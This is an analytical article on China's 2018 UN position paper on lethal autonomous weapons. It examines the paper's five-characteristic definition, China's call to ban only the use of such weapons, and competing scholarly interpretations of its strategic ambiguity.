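# China's 2018 UN paper on lethal autonomous weapons and its place in China's military AI position

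## What did China submit to the Geneva weapons talks in April 2018?

In April 2018 China submitted a position paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to a United Nations expert group in Geneva. Diplomats use the term for weapons that could select and attack people without human direction, though governments have never agreed on an exact definition. China's paper included its own, very restrictive description. On 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, a call that was not in the paper. China also asked for less on new law in the paper than it had in writing sixteen months earlier.

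### The convention and its expert group

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, describes it as a framework convention with five protocols and room for more. The CCW was a natural place to take autonomous weapons because states could add a protocol on them without reopening the rest of the treaty. While Kane was in office, sixteen countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, spoke in favour of taking the issue to the CCW.

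The CCW also included the major military powers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a ban, counted 125 parties shortly before the April session, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The trade-off for including these powers is that the CCW decides by consensus, which Kane points out lets a single state block a decision. China could therefore have stopped any new protocol on its own, as could the United States or Russia.

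CCW parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every fifth year, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Fifth Review Conference, held on 12 to 16 December 2016, created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which later received China's paper. The United Nations' *最后报告* (2017), the Chinese text of the next annual meeting's final report, records the decision. Any CCW party may send a delegation to the GGE, so it is not the small panel of specialists its name suggests. In April 2018, 84 countries attended, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That session was the GGE's second meeting and the fifth CCW meeting on LAWS since 2014.

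The GGE had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), it was to meet for ten days that year, in April and August, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, and to adopt its report by consensus. The first substantive item on its agenda was "characterisation", which meant trying to identify the features that distinguish the weapons under discussion. The next items were the human role in the use of lethal force, possible military applications, and policy options, in that order. Delegates discussed characterisation on 9 and 10 April and reached the policy options on 13 April, the last day of the April session.

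They made limited progress on the first item. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*, a bulletin by a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes states disagreeing over whether they needed a working definition at all, how to go about writing one and what to put in it, and at times speaking past one another. Gill had laid out four ways to proceed:

- set aside the features that do not matter to the CCW and keep the ones that do;
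- collect every proposed feature in a master list, then test each against technical, legal or security criteria;
- ask which functions and decisions people hand over to machines, and who answers for them;
- start from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

Some delegations thought LAWS already existed, while others thought existing weapons were not the subject. Several questions were left for later: whether a weapon had to be lethal to count, whether a "stop button" excluded it, and how far self-learning was part of the idea. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), these could wait because states could proceed step by step without agreeing on every characteristic. China's paper answered each of these questions.

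Delegations were even further apart on policy. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2* covers the opening exchange, in which the Non-Aligned Movement, Costa Rica and Sri Lanka pressed for a treaty. France and Germany had proposed a legally non-binding political declaration, which Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg supported. Pakistan, Chile and Egypt wanted national moratoriums on development. Other delegations thought existing law was enough. By the end of August, the GGE had agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" and a recommendation to meet for another ten days in 2019, but it had not agreed on any new rules.

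### China's first paper, December 2016

China had already submitted a written position in 2016, at the conference that created the GGE. The *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* opens with definition, which it calls the precondition for discussing anything else. China asked states to agree on the levels of autonomy and how to measure them, to distinguish autonomy from automation and remote control, and to define the human role strictly. It considered "meaningful human control" and "human judgement", the terms many campaigners and governments preferred, too vague.

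China next accepted that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs LAWS in principle, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to military gain. But it argued that the law would not work well in practice. It doubted that such weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, said they could not make decisions about proportionality, and said it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did.

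Third, China addressed national weapons reviews, the remedy many governments favoured, in which a state checks a new weapon against international law before fielding it. China thought these reviews were useful but insufficient, because they differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, the 1995 CCW protocol that restricts lasers designed to blind.

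China proposed rules on using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), not on building them. The paper conceded that LAWS would suit very dangerous missions, such as those where soldiers face nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But it warned that both developing and using them would make war cheaper and easier to start, and therefore more frequent. It also said that such systems could not effectively tell soldiers from civilians. Until states found a solution, the paper said, they should be cautious in using LAWS and above all prevent their indiscriminate use against civilians.

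China was still talking about prohibition at the GGE's first session in November 2017. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a daily report on that meeting, records China's view that weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law should be prohibited. This position is weaker than it may sound, because humanitarian law already forbids such weapons. It leaves open whether autonomous weapons are among them and whether a new protocol is needed to say so.

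### The paper of April 2018

China's new paper was one of seven working papers for the April session. Russia sent one on a working definition, the United States one on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, and Argentina one on strengthening weapons reviews. China's is titled "Position Paper" and has the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it under 8 April 2018, but it lists papers for the August session under the same date, so the date is not reliable evidence of when China submitted the paper. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, places its release just a few days before the delegation's statement of 13 April. Her article, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), came out on 17 April and is the source for the quotations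 from China's paper here.

China understood LAWS to mean fully autonomous lethal systems, and it was doubtful about a uniform standard. It listed five characteristics of such systems: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. This contributed directly to the first item on the GGE's agenda. In 2016 China had told others that they needed to define the weapons, and it now attempted a definition itself.

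On the second item, the human role, China presented human-machine interaction as a safeguard. In Kania's extract, such interaction is "conducive to the prevention of indiscriminate killing and maiming" that results from a "breakaway from human control". Concern about such a breakaway is narrower than the concern of states that wanted a person to approve each attack, because an operator who only supervises a weapon, and can step in when it goes wrong, also guards against a breakaway.

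The United Nations summary of the session contains a very similar phrase but does not name the delegation behind it. According to the passage, programming alone cannot make a machine comply with humanitarian law, so states need positive measures to prevent indiscriminate harm after a "breakaway of human control". To develop those measures, states would first have to clarify "meaningful human control" and "human judgment". China had singled out these two terms as vague in 2016. The resemblance makes China a likely source for the passage but does not prove it.

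Others besides China found the vocabulary loose. Gill's list of terms for further discussion paired six qualifiers, from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of", with eight nouns, including supervision, control, judgment and decision. Delegations agreed that the human element was essential, and they were able to agree partly because nobody had yet defined it.

China again saw some value in national weapons reviews. Kania quotes it questioning whether LAWS are capable of "effectively distinguishing between soldiers and civilians" and calling on all countries to "exercise precaution" and, in particular, to refrain from indiscriminate use against civilians. This humanitarian language is close to that of 2016, and like the earlier appeal it concerns how states use the weapons. The call for precaution also creates no obligation, so a government could agree to it and still field any weapons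 it wanted, as long as it considered its own conduct careful.

In its last point, China stressed the importance of AI for development and objected to "any pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede AI. Part of this was ordinary GGE language. The agenda item on policy options already included the words "without prejudging policy outcomes", and several delegations did not want weapons rules to spill over into civilian industry. But the guiding principle the GGE later adopted, as given in the United Nations report, protects progress in, and access to, "peaceful uses" of intelligent autonomous technologies. The sentence Kania quotes from China protects "the development of AI technology" without that limit. Kania notes that the line between military and civilian AI is already blurred, and that China's national strategy of "civil-military fusion" blurs it further. Read literally,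 China's objection could cover weapons research as well as research on medicine or transport.

### From a protocol to "general legal norms"

Kania found no support in the new paper for a legally binding agreement, the largest change from the earlier one. In 2016 China had asked for a protocol to fill a legal gap, but it now recommended "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" to LAWS.

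The two formulas start from different views of the law. In 2016 China argued that a protocol was needed because the existing rules applied but were not enough, and national reviews could not make up the difference. The 2018 formula does not identify such a gap. Under it, states would consider how existing norms apply, a discussion that could go on for years. The formula is also vague about what the discussion should lead to, so a state could accept it whether it thought existing law was sufficient or expected the discussion to expose a gap and produce a treaty.

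Researchers disagree about how significant the omission is. Kania treats it as part of an evolution in China's diplomacy towards a position that kept more options open. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, see more continuity. In an extract from the article included in an online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they describe China in 2018 as "continuing to endorse" a legally binding instrument.

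The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the paper is kept separate from the delegation's statement. Kania is describing the paper, which on her reading does not contain a request for a protocol. The Chinese government did ask for one that same week, when its delegation spoke on 13 April about negotiating a new protocol to the CCW. That proposal should not be read into the paper, but leaving it out would not mean that China had given up on a treaty, and the extracts contain no sentence in which China takes back what it wrote in 2016.

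In 2016 China supported a rule on the use of LAWS without defining the term, so it was unclear how many weapons the rule would cover. The April 2018 paper described what China meant by LAWS, which changed what a protocol would apply to if states ever agreed on one. The value of any ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would depend on how many real systems fitted that description.

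## Which weapons have all five characteristics?

The 2018 paper is not entirely clear about whether a weapon needs all five characteristics to count as LAWS. If it does, China's definition covers hardly any weapons that a military would want to build.

### What each characteristic requires

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces China's definition and eleven others from governments and international organisations. China's definition begins, "LAWS should include but not be limited to the following 5 basic characteristics".

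Lethality means a "sufficient pay load" and the means to kill. This excludes unarmed scout drones and radar jammers, however autonomous they are. Weapons meant to destroy equipment still count as lethal, since a missile built to hit a tank also carries enough explosive to kill people.

Autonomy means that people neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task". The definition does not specify when a task begins. If it begins at launch, a weapon can be autonomous even though a soldier chooses when and where to launch it. If it begins with planning, almost no weapon would qualify. Even on the first reading, a single human approval during the attack disqualifies a weapon. Supervision does too, because the definition rules out human control as well as human help. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that a machine can work without human help and still be under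 human control, for instance when an operator watches it and can override it.

Impossibility of termination means that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". This overlaps heavily with autonomy, because a person who can switch a weapon off still has some control over it. The characteristic makes a difference mainly for weapons that stop by themselves, such as a munition with a timer that deactivates it. It is unclear whether China would count those. According to the United Nations summary of the April session, delegations discussed whether weapons that can self-destruct or deactivate themselves belonged in the talks.

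Indiscriminate effect means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A weapon that occasionally mistakes a bus for a tank does not qualify, because it still distinguishes between targets, though badly. The weapon China describes would attack either vehicle.

Evolution means that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". A target-recognition program that engineers train in a laboratory and freeze before deployment does not meet this condition, because it no longer learns. A drone that learns in flight to correct for wind does not meet it either, if its designers expected it to. The condition is also hard to test in advance, because a reviewer would have to predict whether the weapon will go beyond what people expect of it.

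### All five, or only some?

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as a LAWS, adding another condition can only narrow the category or leave it unchanged. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to demanding definitions in general because every added requirement excludes some systems that plausibly belong. Such definitions are also easy to escape. If a manufacturer added an abort command to a weapon with all five characteristics, the weapon would no longer count as a LAWS, even if it still learned and attacked everything it encountered.

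Having just one of the characteristics cannot make a weapon a LAWS, because every rifle would then qualify by being lethal. But the paper's phrase "include but not be limited to" can plausibly be read in two ways.

On the first reading, every LAWS has at least these five characteristics, and states might add more. The open-ended wording could then only narrow the definition, because each addition would be another condition for a weapon to meet. On the second reading, the five are typical features, and a weapon might count with four of them, or with three and something China did not list. This reading covers more weapons, but we can't work out how many because the definition contains no threshold. Negotiators would have to supply one before they could use the list in a treaty.

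The definition does not contain the word "all", so the text alone does not settle whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as LAWS. That is still the more likely reading. Kania adopted it within days, concluding that a system with a failsafe for shutting it down would not be LAWS. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the open-ended wording and then refers to weapons "with all of the five characteristics". This later paper cannot prove what China meant in 2018, but it shows how China itself interpreted nearly identical wording four years later.

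### Five cases

The table applies the joint reading to five weapons. The cases and answers are the author's illustration, not China's. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility of termination | Indiscriminate effect | Evolution | All five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes, if it has no timer or remote switch | Yes | No | No |
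| Loitering munition that an operator can recall | Yes | No, the operator keeps some control | No | No, it looks for particular targets | No | No |
| Loitering munition that selects targets and that nobody can recall | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning drone swarm with an abort command | Yes | No, while someone can abort | No | Depends on how it selects targets | Yes, if it learns more than people expected | No |
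| Hypothetical weapon that learns in the field, attacks whatever it meets and has no off switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learns more than people expected | Yes |

Of the four realistic weapons, the mine comes closest to having all five characteristics, although it contains no AI. Taddeo and Blanchard call mines automatic rather than autonomous, because a mine only reacts to a trigger such as a footstep. China's definition doesn't make this distinction, so only the evolution condition excludes mines. Excluding them is sensible, since the CCW already has a protocol on mines. But the loitering munition that nobody can recall also fails the evolution condition, as well as the one on indiscriminate effect. It finds a target and kills with no one able to intervene, which is much of what worries the states that want new law.

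The swarm is harder to classify because its abort command may not work. An enemy might jam the signal, or the swarm might attack before the operator can react. If impossibility of termination refers to a weapon's design, the swarm falls outside the definition in both cases. If it refers to what people can do at a given moment, the swarm becomes a LAWS when the jamming starts and stops being one when the jamming ends. Lundgren and Wood see a similar problem in other definitions that depend on what a system can do at the time, and they prefer to classify systems by what they do when working properly. That approach is simpler, but here it would permanently exempt a weapon even if its radio link were unreliable.

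### Unlawful already, and of little military use

Indiscriminate effect creates a legal difficulty because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already forbids attacks with weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that kills regardless of target is one of these. If the five characteristics are read jointly, using any weapon in China's category would therefore be unlawful even without a new protocol. In 2017 China had wanted to prohibit weapons that cannot meet humanitarian law, and in 2018 it made failure to meet that law part of its description of LAWS. A new ban could still spare states from arguing over each weapon separately, but it would forbid little that the law now allows.

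Evolution raises a related problem. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review their weapons, and Lundgren and Wood argue that no state could complete a review of a weapon that changes its own behaviour after testing. They say that a definition that makes a weapon's use necessarily unlawful is not neutral, because a ban is then the only reasonable conclusion. This is a little unfair to the definition they are criticising, by Taddeo and Blanchard, which says only that an autonomous weapon "may" be able to change its own rules. The objection applies better to China's definition, which requires learning.

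Learning is worth mentioning somewhere because it is a large part of what makes AI weapons hard to predict. Of the twelve definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard compare, only the French and Chinese ones stress it. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a UN research institute's observation that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system that reviewers examined. This is a reason to have special rules for weapons that learn, but not to leave out weapons that don't.

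A commander has little reason to want such a weapon, because its own side could not stop it and it might go on killing after a ceasefire or attack the troops who launched it. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, criticising an earlier British definition, says it is highly unlikely that any state would develop weapons it could not predict. Kania expects that the Chinese military will also insist on weapons it can control.

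Impossibility of termination is plausible on its own. Armies fire shells that nobody can call back, and a drone built to work under jamming may have no link for stopping it. But a shell flies briefly towards a place that someone chose. It is hard to think of a mission for a weapon that nobody can stop and that also attacks regardless of target.

Chinese delegates told Qiao-Franco and Bode that they did not consider the definition narrow. According to the extract in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they expected rapid advances to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in countries like the United States. They may well be right, but a lack of oversight gives a weapon only autonomy and, perhaps, impossibility of termination. Such a weapon could still distinguish between targets and never learn anything new, so the delegates' answer does not really address the two researchers'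 complaint that China had set "an extremely high threshold" for regulation.

### Other definitions before the GGE

Other governments also described weapons that did not yet exist. In 2016 France defined LAWS as future systems with no link to the military chain of command, and thought they would most likely learn by themselves. Britain limited the category to machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". These definitions are about as demanding as China's, but neither requires the weapon to be unlawful. France imagined LAWS selecting targets in full compliance with humanitarian law.

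Russia (2018) also kept the category narrow, by excluding weapons from it. In a working paper dated 4 April, it argued that existing highly automated systems should not count as LAWS, and it opposed discussing drones under that heading. The defence-ministry definitions it quoted do not apply to mines. It also doubted that states should define LAWS only by the functions of identifying and hitting a target, because that would include weapons already in service. These exclusions left a future weapon with advanced AI. China and Russia would thus exempt many of the same weapons, but Russia openly defended automation, saying it made attacks more accurate and reduced the risk to civilians. Russia also warned against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones, whereas China's five characteristics describe a weapon that almost anyone would call bad.

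The United States had a much broader definition. Under its 2012 directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A weapon with an off switch can therefore meet the American definition but not China's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also focused on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The Dutch definition of 2017 falls between these and China's. Like China's, it describes an attack that nobody can stop after launch, but the weapon engages targets that match criteria set beforehand. The loitering munition that nobody can recall fits the Dutch definition almost exactly.

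Broad definitions also cause problems. Lundgren and Wood complain that the American one covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, which differ so much that a single label muddies most discussions of them. The GGE has nonetheless moved toward a broad definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to narrow the characterisation in the draft report that followed.

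Other participants wanted to start from human control instead of the machine's features. *Drawing a line* (Minor, 2018) contains the statement that Article 36, a campaign group named like the rule on weapons reviews, gave the GGE on 11 April. The group wanted states to prohibit weapons that leave people too little control, and to let the same standard guide how they use the rest. For example, a commander should understand the likely time and place of an attack well enough to judge whether it is legal. It asked whether someone who turns on a weapon without knowing where, when or what it may strike really makes the "ultimate" decision.

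By that standard, the same loitering munition might be acceptable for ten minutes over empty sea but unacceptable for a day over a city. China's five characteristics mostly describe the device itself, so the munition would be classified the same way in both cases.

Gill, the chair, set out four approaches, and China's list best fits the one in which states collect characteristics and then test whether each is relevant. But the list mixes several kinds of characteristic. Payload and learning are technical features, while autonomy and impossibility of termination concern the relationship between people and the machine. Indiscriminate effect is a consequence, which is where another of Gill's approaches starts.

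China presented the list in the debate of 9 and 10 April. Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, summarises what each delegation said there, though not exhaustively, and records no direct reply to China. Several delegations did take positions on parts of the list:

- Belgium also mentioned total autonomy and a "stop" button, and worried about unpredictable machine decisions.
- Bulgaria, Italy and Kazakhstan wanted to concentrate on fully autonomous weapons.
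- Pakistan thought it sufficient that a system could kill without any human input.
- Austria found technical and cumulative definitions unhelpful, and preferred to work out how much human control was necessary.
- Switzerland said states should not rule out a weapon because it had an off switch or could change from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous.

States also disagreed about lethality, and Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada were beginning to see the word "lethal" as unhelpful. According to the United Nations summary, purely technical criteria were not enough to characterise the weapons. This counts against relying on payload or learning alone, but is compatible with China's conditions about human control.

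## Why a ban on use but not development, and how did analysts read it?

On 13 April, the last day of the session, China called for a ban while delegates were discussing what to do next. Kania reports that the delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the delegation what the ban would cover. According to Wareham, China replied that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them.

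Neither account gives China's reasons for the limit, so every explanation is an inference. The limit was not new, since the protocol China asked for in 2016 also concerned the use of LAWS. According to Wareham, the new element was China's stated desire to negotiate and conclude a ban.

### A supporter with an asterisk

On 13 April, the campaign added China, Colombia and Djibouti to its list of countries calling for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. Together with Austria, which had joined on 9 April, they took the total from 22 to 26. China's name has an asterisk, with a note that its call covers use, but not development or production. China has the same asterisk on the campaign's longer list of 32 states that wanted some kind of new treaty or protocol.

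The campaign presumably wanted China on the list because it was the only permanent member of the Security Council calling for a ban. The other four, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, all explicitly rejected negotiations on new law during the session.

The asterisk covers only one of the two differences between China and the campaign. They also defined LAWS differently. The campaign's briefing note for delegates described them as systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. That description includes a loitering munition that picks its own targets and nobody can recall, which lacks at least one of China's five characteristics. China and the campaign could therefore both support a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" but disagree, for almost every weapon that anyone might build, about whether the ban covered it.

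As Kania and Wareham report its wording, the delegation's call was not tied to the five characteristics. But China's paper had just described LAWS as fully autonomous lethal systems, so other delegates had good reason to read the call with the paper in mind. Taddeo and Blanchard use China to illustrate a wider problem with such lists. Thirty states had reportedly endorsed a ban by August 2020, but without a shared definition it is hard to identify which weapons to ban, let alone enforce the ban.

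### What a use-only ban permits

Under a use-only ban, a state can design, test, manufacture and stockpile a weapon, and train soldiers to operate it. The state breaks the ban only when it uses the weapon.

A ban on use alone has a precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Several powers kept large stocks of chemical weapons for decades, and Iraq used its own against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned their development, production and stockpiling as well.

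The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China had named as its model in 2016, also deals mostly with use. Its first article forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or keeping such lasers, and the campaign wanted much broader restrictions.

| Activity | China's call of 13 April 2018 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Campaign's demand |
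|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Allowed | Not prohibited | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Not prohibited | Banned |
| Transfer to others | Allowed, if "use only" is literal | Banned | Not named, but a production ban would leave little to transfer |
| Use | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If the delegation meant "use only" literally, China's proposal was a little weaker than the laser rules it was modeled on, which also ban exports.

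The laser protocol also covers only a small category of weapons. It allows armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of legitimate laser use. States could give up one kind of laser without giving up the technology, which is probably part of the protocol's appeal as a model for a country that wants military AI. The analogy is limited because a weapon with all five of China's characteristics is impractical, whereas some armies might have wanted a laser built to blind soldiers.

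A use-only ban is also hard to enforce. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, discuss the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2s had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Outsiders found it difficult to establish who was right, because a drone looks the same from the ground whether or not someone is supervising it. A use-only ban lets an army own a weapon that has both supervised and autonomous modes, and forbids only the use of the autonomous one.

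This is a serious weakness, but a ban on development would also be hard to check. Much of the software that lets a civilian drone navigate and recognise objects is also useful in a weapon, so inspectors would have to decide which engineers were working on weapons. A government might also want to build a prohibited weapon to learn how to defend against it, or to have one ready if an enemy broke the rules. These are reasonable grounds for banning only use, and they would fit the objection in China's paper to anything that might impede AI, but there is no record that the delegation gave them.

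### Kania's case for "strategic ambiguity"

Kania uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean that China was keeping its position vague enough to leave its options open. She doesn't cite any Chinese document that states this aim. Her case is circumstantial, and she presents much of it as a possibility.

She begins with the narrow definition, arguing that a ban on weapons with the five characteristics could be "a symbol" while implicitly legitimising semi-autonomous weapons and even fully autonomous ones that lack some of the characteristics. This is the strongest part of her case because, if a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, the ban has this effect whether or not China intended it.

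Kania also compares the diplomats' definition with one in a 2011 PLA dictionary of military terms, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". According to the dictionary, such weapons often include systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions, and military robots are an example. Kania finds the diplomats' definition much more stringent, and suspects that China's diplomacy and its military's approach may not match.

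The two definitions don't contradict each other, since the dictionary explains a term to soldiers while the diplomats were describing weapons that states might restrict. But they overlap very little. A weapon that distinguishes enemy targets does not have an indiscriminate effect, so a weapon that works as the dictionary describes would lack at least one of the five characteristics. The PLA could therefore build every weapon in its own category without building any that China had offered to ban. Kania notes that the dictionary was already seven years old and that the PLA's thinking had changed, so it is weak evidence of what officers wanted in 2018.

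Kania's third piece of evidence is that on 13 April, the same day as the statement in Geneva, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which would also explore new ideas for swarm combat. She thinks the two announcements together illustrate that China's commitment in Geneva was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

She is right about that, but the contest doesn't show bad faith. China had told the campaign that it did not support a ban on development, and a contest is a form of development. Kania also doesn't report whether the drones would carry weapons or choose targets, and a swarm can fly and coordinate by itself without doing either. The shared date is not evidence that the air force and the diplomats planned the announcements together.

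Kania also discusses the PLA's doctrine of "legal warfare", in which law is something to exploit in a conflict. An army tries to gain "legal principle superiority" over its opponent and uses "restriction through law" to make the opponent's conduct look illegitimate. Kania suggests that, in line with this approach, China might stay ambiguous on legal questions about LAWS so that it could develop the weapons while sounding sympathetic to the states that wanted a ban.

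This general doctrine explains how ambiguity could be useful to China, but it can't establish what a particular delegation was doing on a given day. China's record in other negotiations is mixed. Kania writes that in talks on cyber security, China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while developing its own offensive cyber capabilities, and that its reported rejection of a UN group's final report in 2017 contributed to the collapse of that process. But she also cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

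A final possibility is that China wanted to put pressure on the United States. Democratic governments are more sensitive to public opinion on killer robots, so a call for a ban could embarrass them at home while causing China's government much less trouble. Kania says only that this is "worth considering". It is plausible, but nothing in the statement or the paper confirms it.

Kania also gives reasons to doubt that the PLA wants fully autonomous weapons. Its command culture favours centralised control. Commanders are reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom, and she expects them to be more reluctant with machines, particularly while AI is brittle and unpredictable. The PLA is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, which has political reasons to worry about machines that behave unexpectedly. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked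 whether it loved the Party.

This point complicates the charge of ambiguity. If the PLA does not want to use weapons that escape human control, China could sincerely support a ban on them without giving anything up. According to Kania, the PLA seems more comfortable with weapons that a person supervises without approving each attack. China's definition does not cover those weapons.

### What the Chinese delegates said

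The Chinese delegates who denied that the definition was narrow did so in interviews with Qiao-Franco and Bode for an article in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*. The two researchers studied how "practices", meaning what people in an institution routinely do and say, shape Chinese ideas about how much control people should keep over machines. They looked at practices in China's economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy.

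The method is good for finding out how officials explain a policy, which is hard to learn from published documents, but less useful for finding out why the government adopted it. Diplomats who have to defend a definition have an incentive to call it reasonable, and they may not know how others in Beijing settled on it.

The delegates' reply shows that they had US weapons in mind, since they used the United States as their example when they predicted weapons with no human oversight.

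Other research supports this. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, finds that Chinese strategists treat the United States as both a benchmark and a role model, and that American success in AI is a main source of their anxiety. Bode, Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that China's interest in a ban has more to do with geopolitics than with the ethical concerns of most campaigners. They trace China's worry to the quick American victory over Iraq in the Gulf War and to later American drone strikes in the Middle East. They suggest a ban could help China restrain its adversaries.

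If China mainly feared an American lead in autonomous weapons, as this explanation holds, one would expect it to want a ban on development too, because a use-only ban leaves the lead intact. Banning only use makes more sense if China also wanted to be free to catch up. Bode and colleagues describe Chinese loitering munitions, including the CH-901 and the WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. They found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons.

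Qiao-Franco and Bode call China's position ambivalent and attribute this to competing practices that pull it in different directions, rather than to a single plan. If Kania is right, China is vague because vagueness is useful, and its position should become clearer only when clarity becomes more useful. If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, it is vague at least partly because different parts of the Chinese system want different things, and the position could shift as one of them gains influence. Both accounts are equally consistent with China's statement in favour of a ban coming on the same day as an air force swarm contest.

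### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

More recent writers mostly agree that the definition is narrow. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls the line China has drawn "remarkably narrow". He uses China's 2022 restatement of the five characteristics and reads it as requiring a weapon to have all five. He considers China's stance comfortable and low-risk because it effectively excludes many autonomous weapons, including ones China is developing.

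Mako's more original argument is that China's proposed ban would not address the most difficult cases of accountability. Humanitarian law requires commanders to answer for unlawful attacks, but it is harder to say who is to blame for a mistake when a weapon operates mostly on its own and a person remains involved to an "appropriate" degree. The ban would not cover such weapons. He adds that China reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons, but that other major powers are similarly secretive.

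Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, are harsher. In a footnote to their work on how soldiers interact with robots, they write that China based its support for a ban on "technologically and logically implausible criteria". They don't argue the point there, and "logically" seems too strong, because one can describe a weapon with all five characteristics without contradiction. It is implausible, though, that an army would want such a weapon. They also treat the paper and the statement as one.

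Britain has also benefited from a demanding definition. Lundgren and Wood point out that its earlier definition allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. They think the definition appears designed for this political purpose, and argue that definitions should be "time-neutral", so that nobody writes one to ensure that the weapons do not exist yet. China's list has much the same problem, although it served to make supporting a ban easy. Two governments with very different politics used narrow definitions, which suggests that such definitions can be explained without a special Chinese doctrine of legal warfare.

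Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) provide the best recent support for Kania in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. They examined official, military and academic sources from China and identified three principles in the domestic debate. The first is the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security, which is close to Kania's thesis. The second is human control led by the Communist Party, which fits her point about command culture. The third is a preference for sovereignty-based ethical frameworks over universal ones. They also found that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics of military AI, so it would be wrong to dismiss the humanitarian language in China's statements as empty rhetoric. However, their evidence concerns Chinese debate as a whole and does not settle what the delegation intended in April 2018.

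Bächle and Liu (2025), in *Showcasing power, performing responsibility*, approach Chinese military AI partly as political communication, and count the meanings people attach to the technology among its effects. From this angle, a call for a ban can serve a political purpose even if no treaty follows. China's call put it on the campaign's list, with a qualifying note that most people would never read.

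How hard China pushed for a protocol after 2018 is better evidence of its intentions than doctrine is. Bode and colleagues, who observed GGE meetings, saw no clear sense of urgency from the Chinese delegation about a binding agreement. A government that badly wanted to restrain its rivals would probably have pushed harder. But the delegation would probably also have shown little urgency if its government had not made up its mind.

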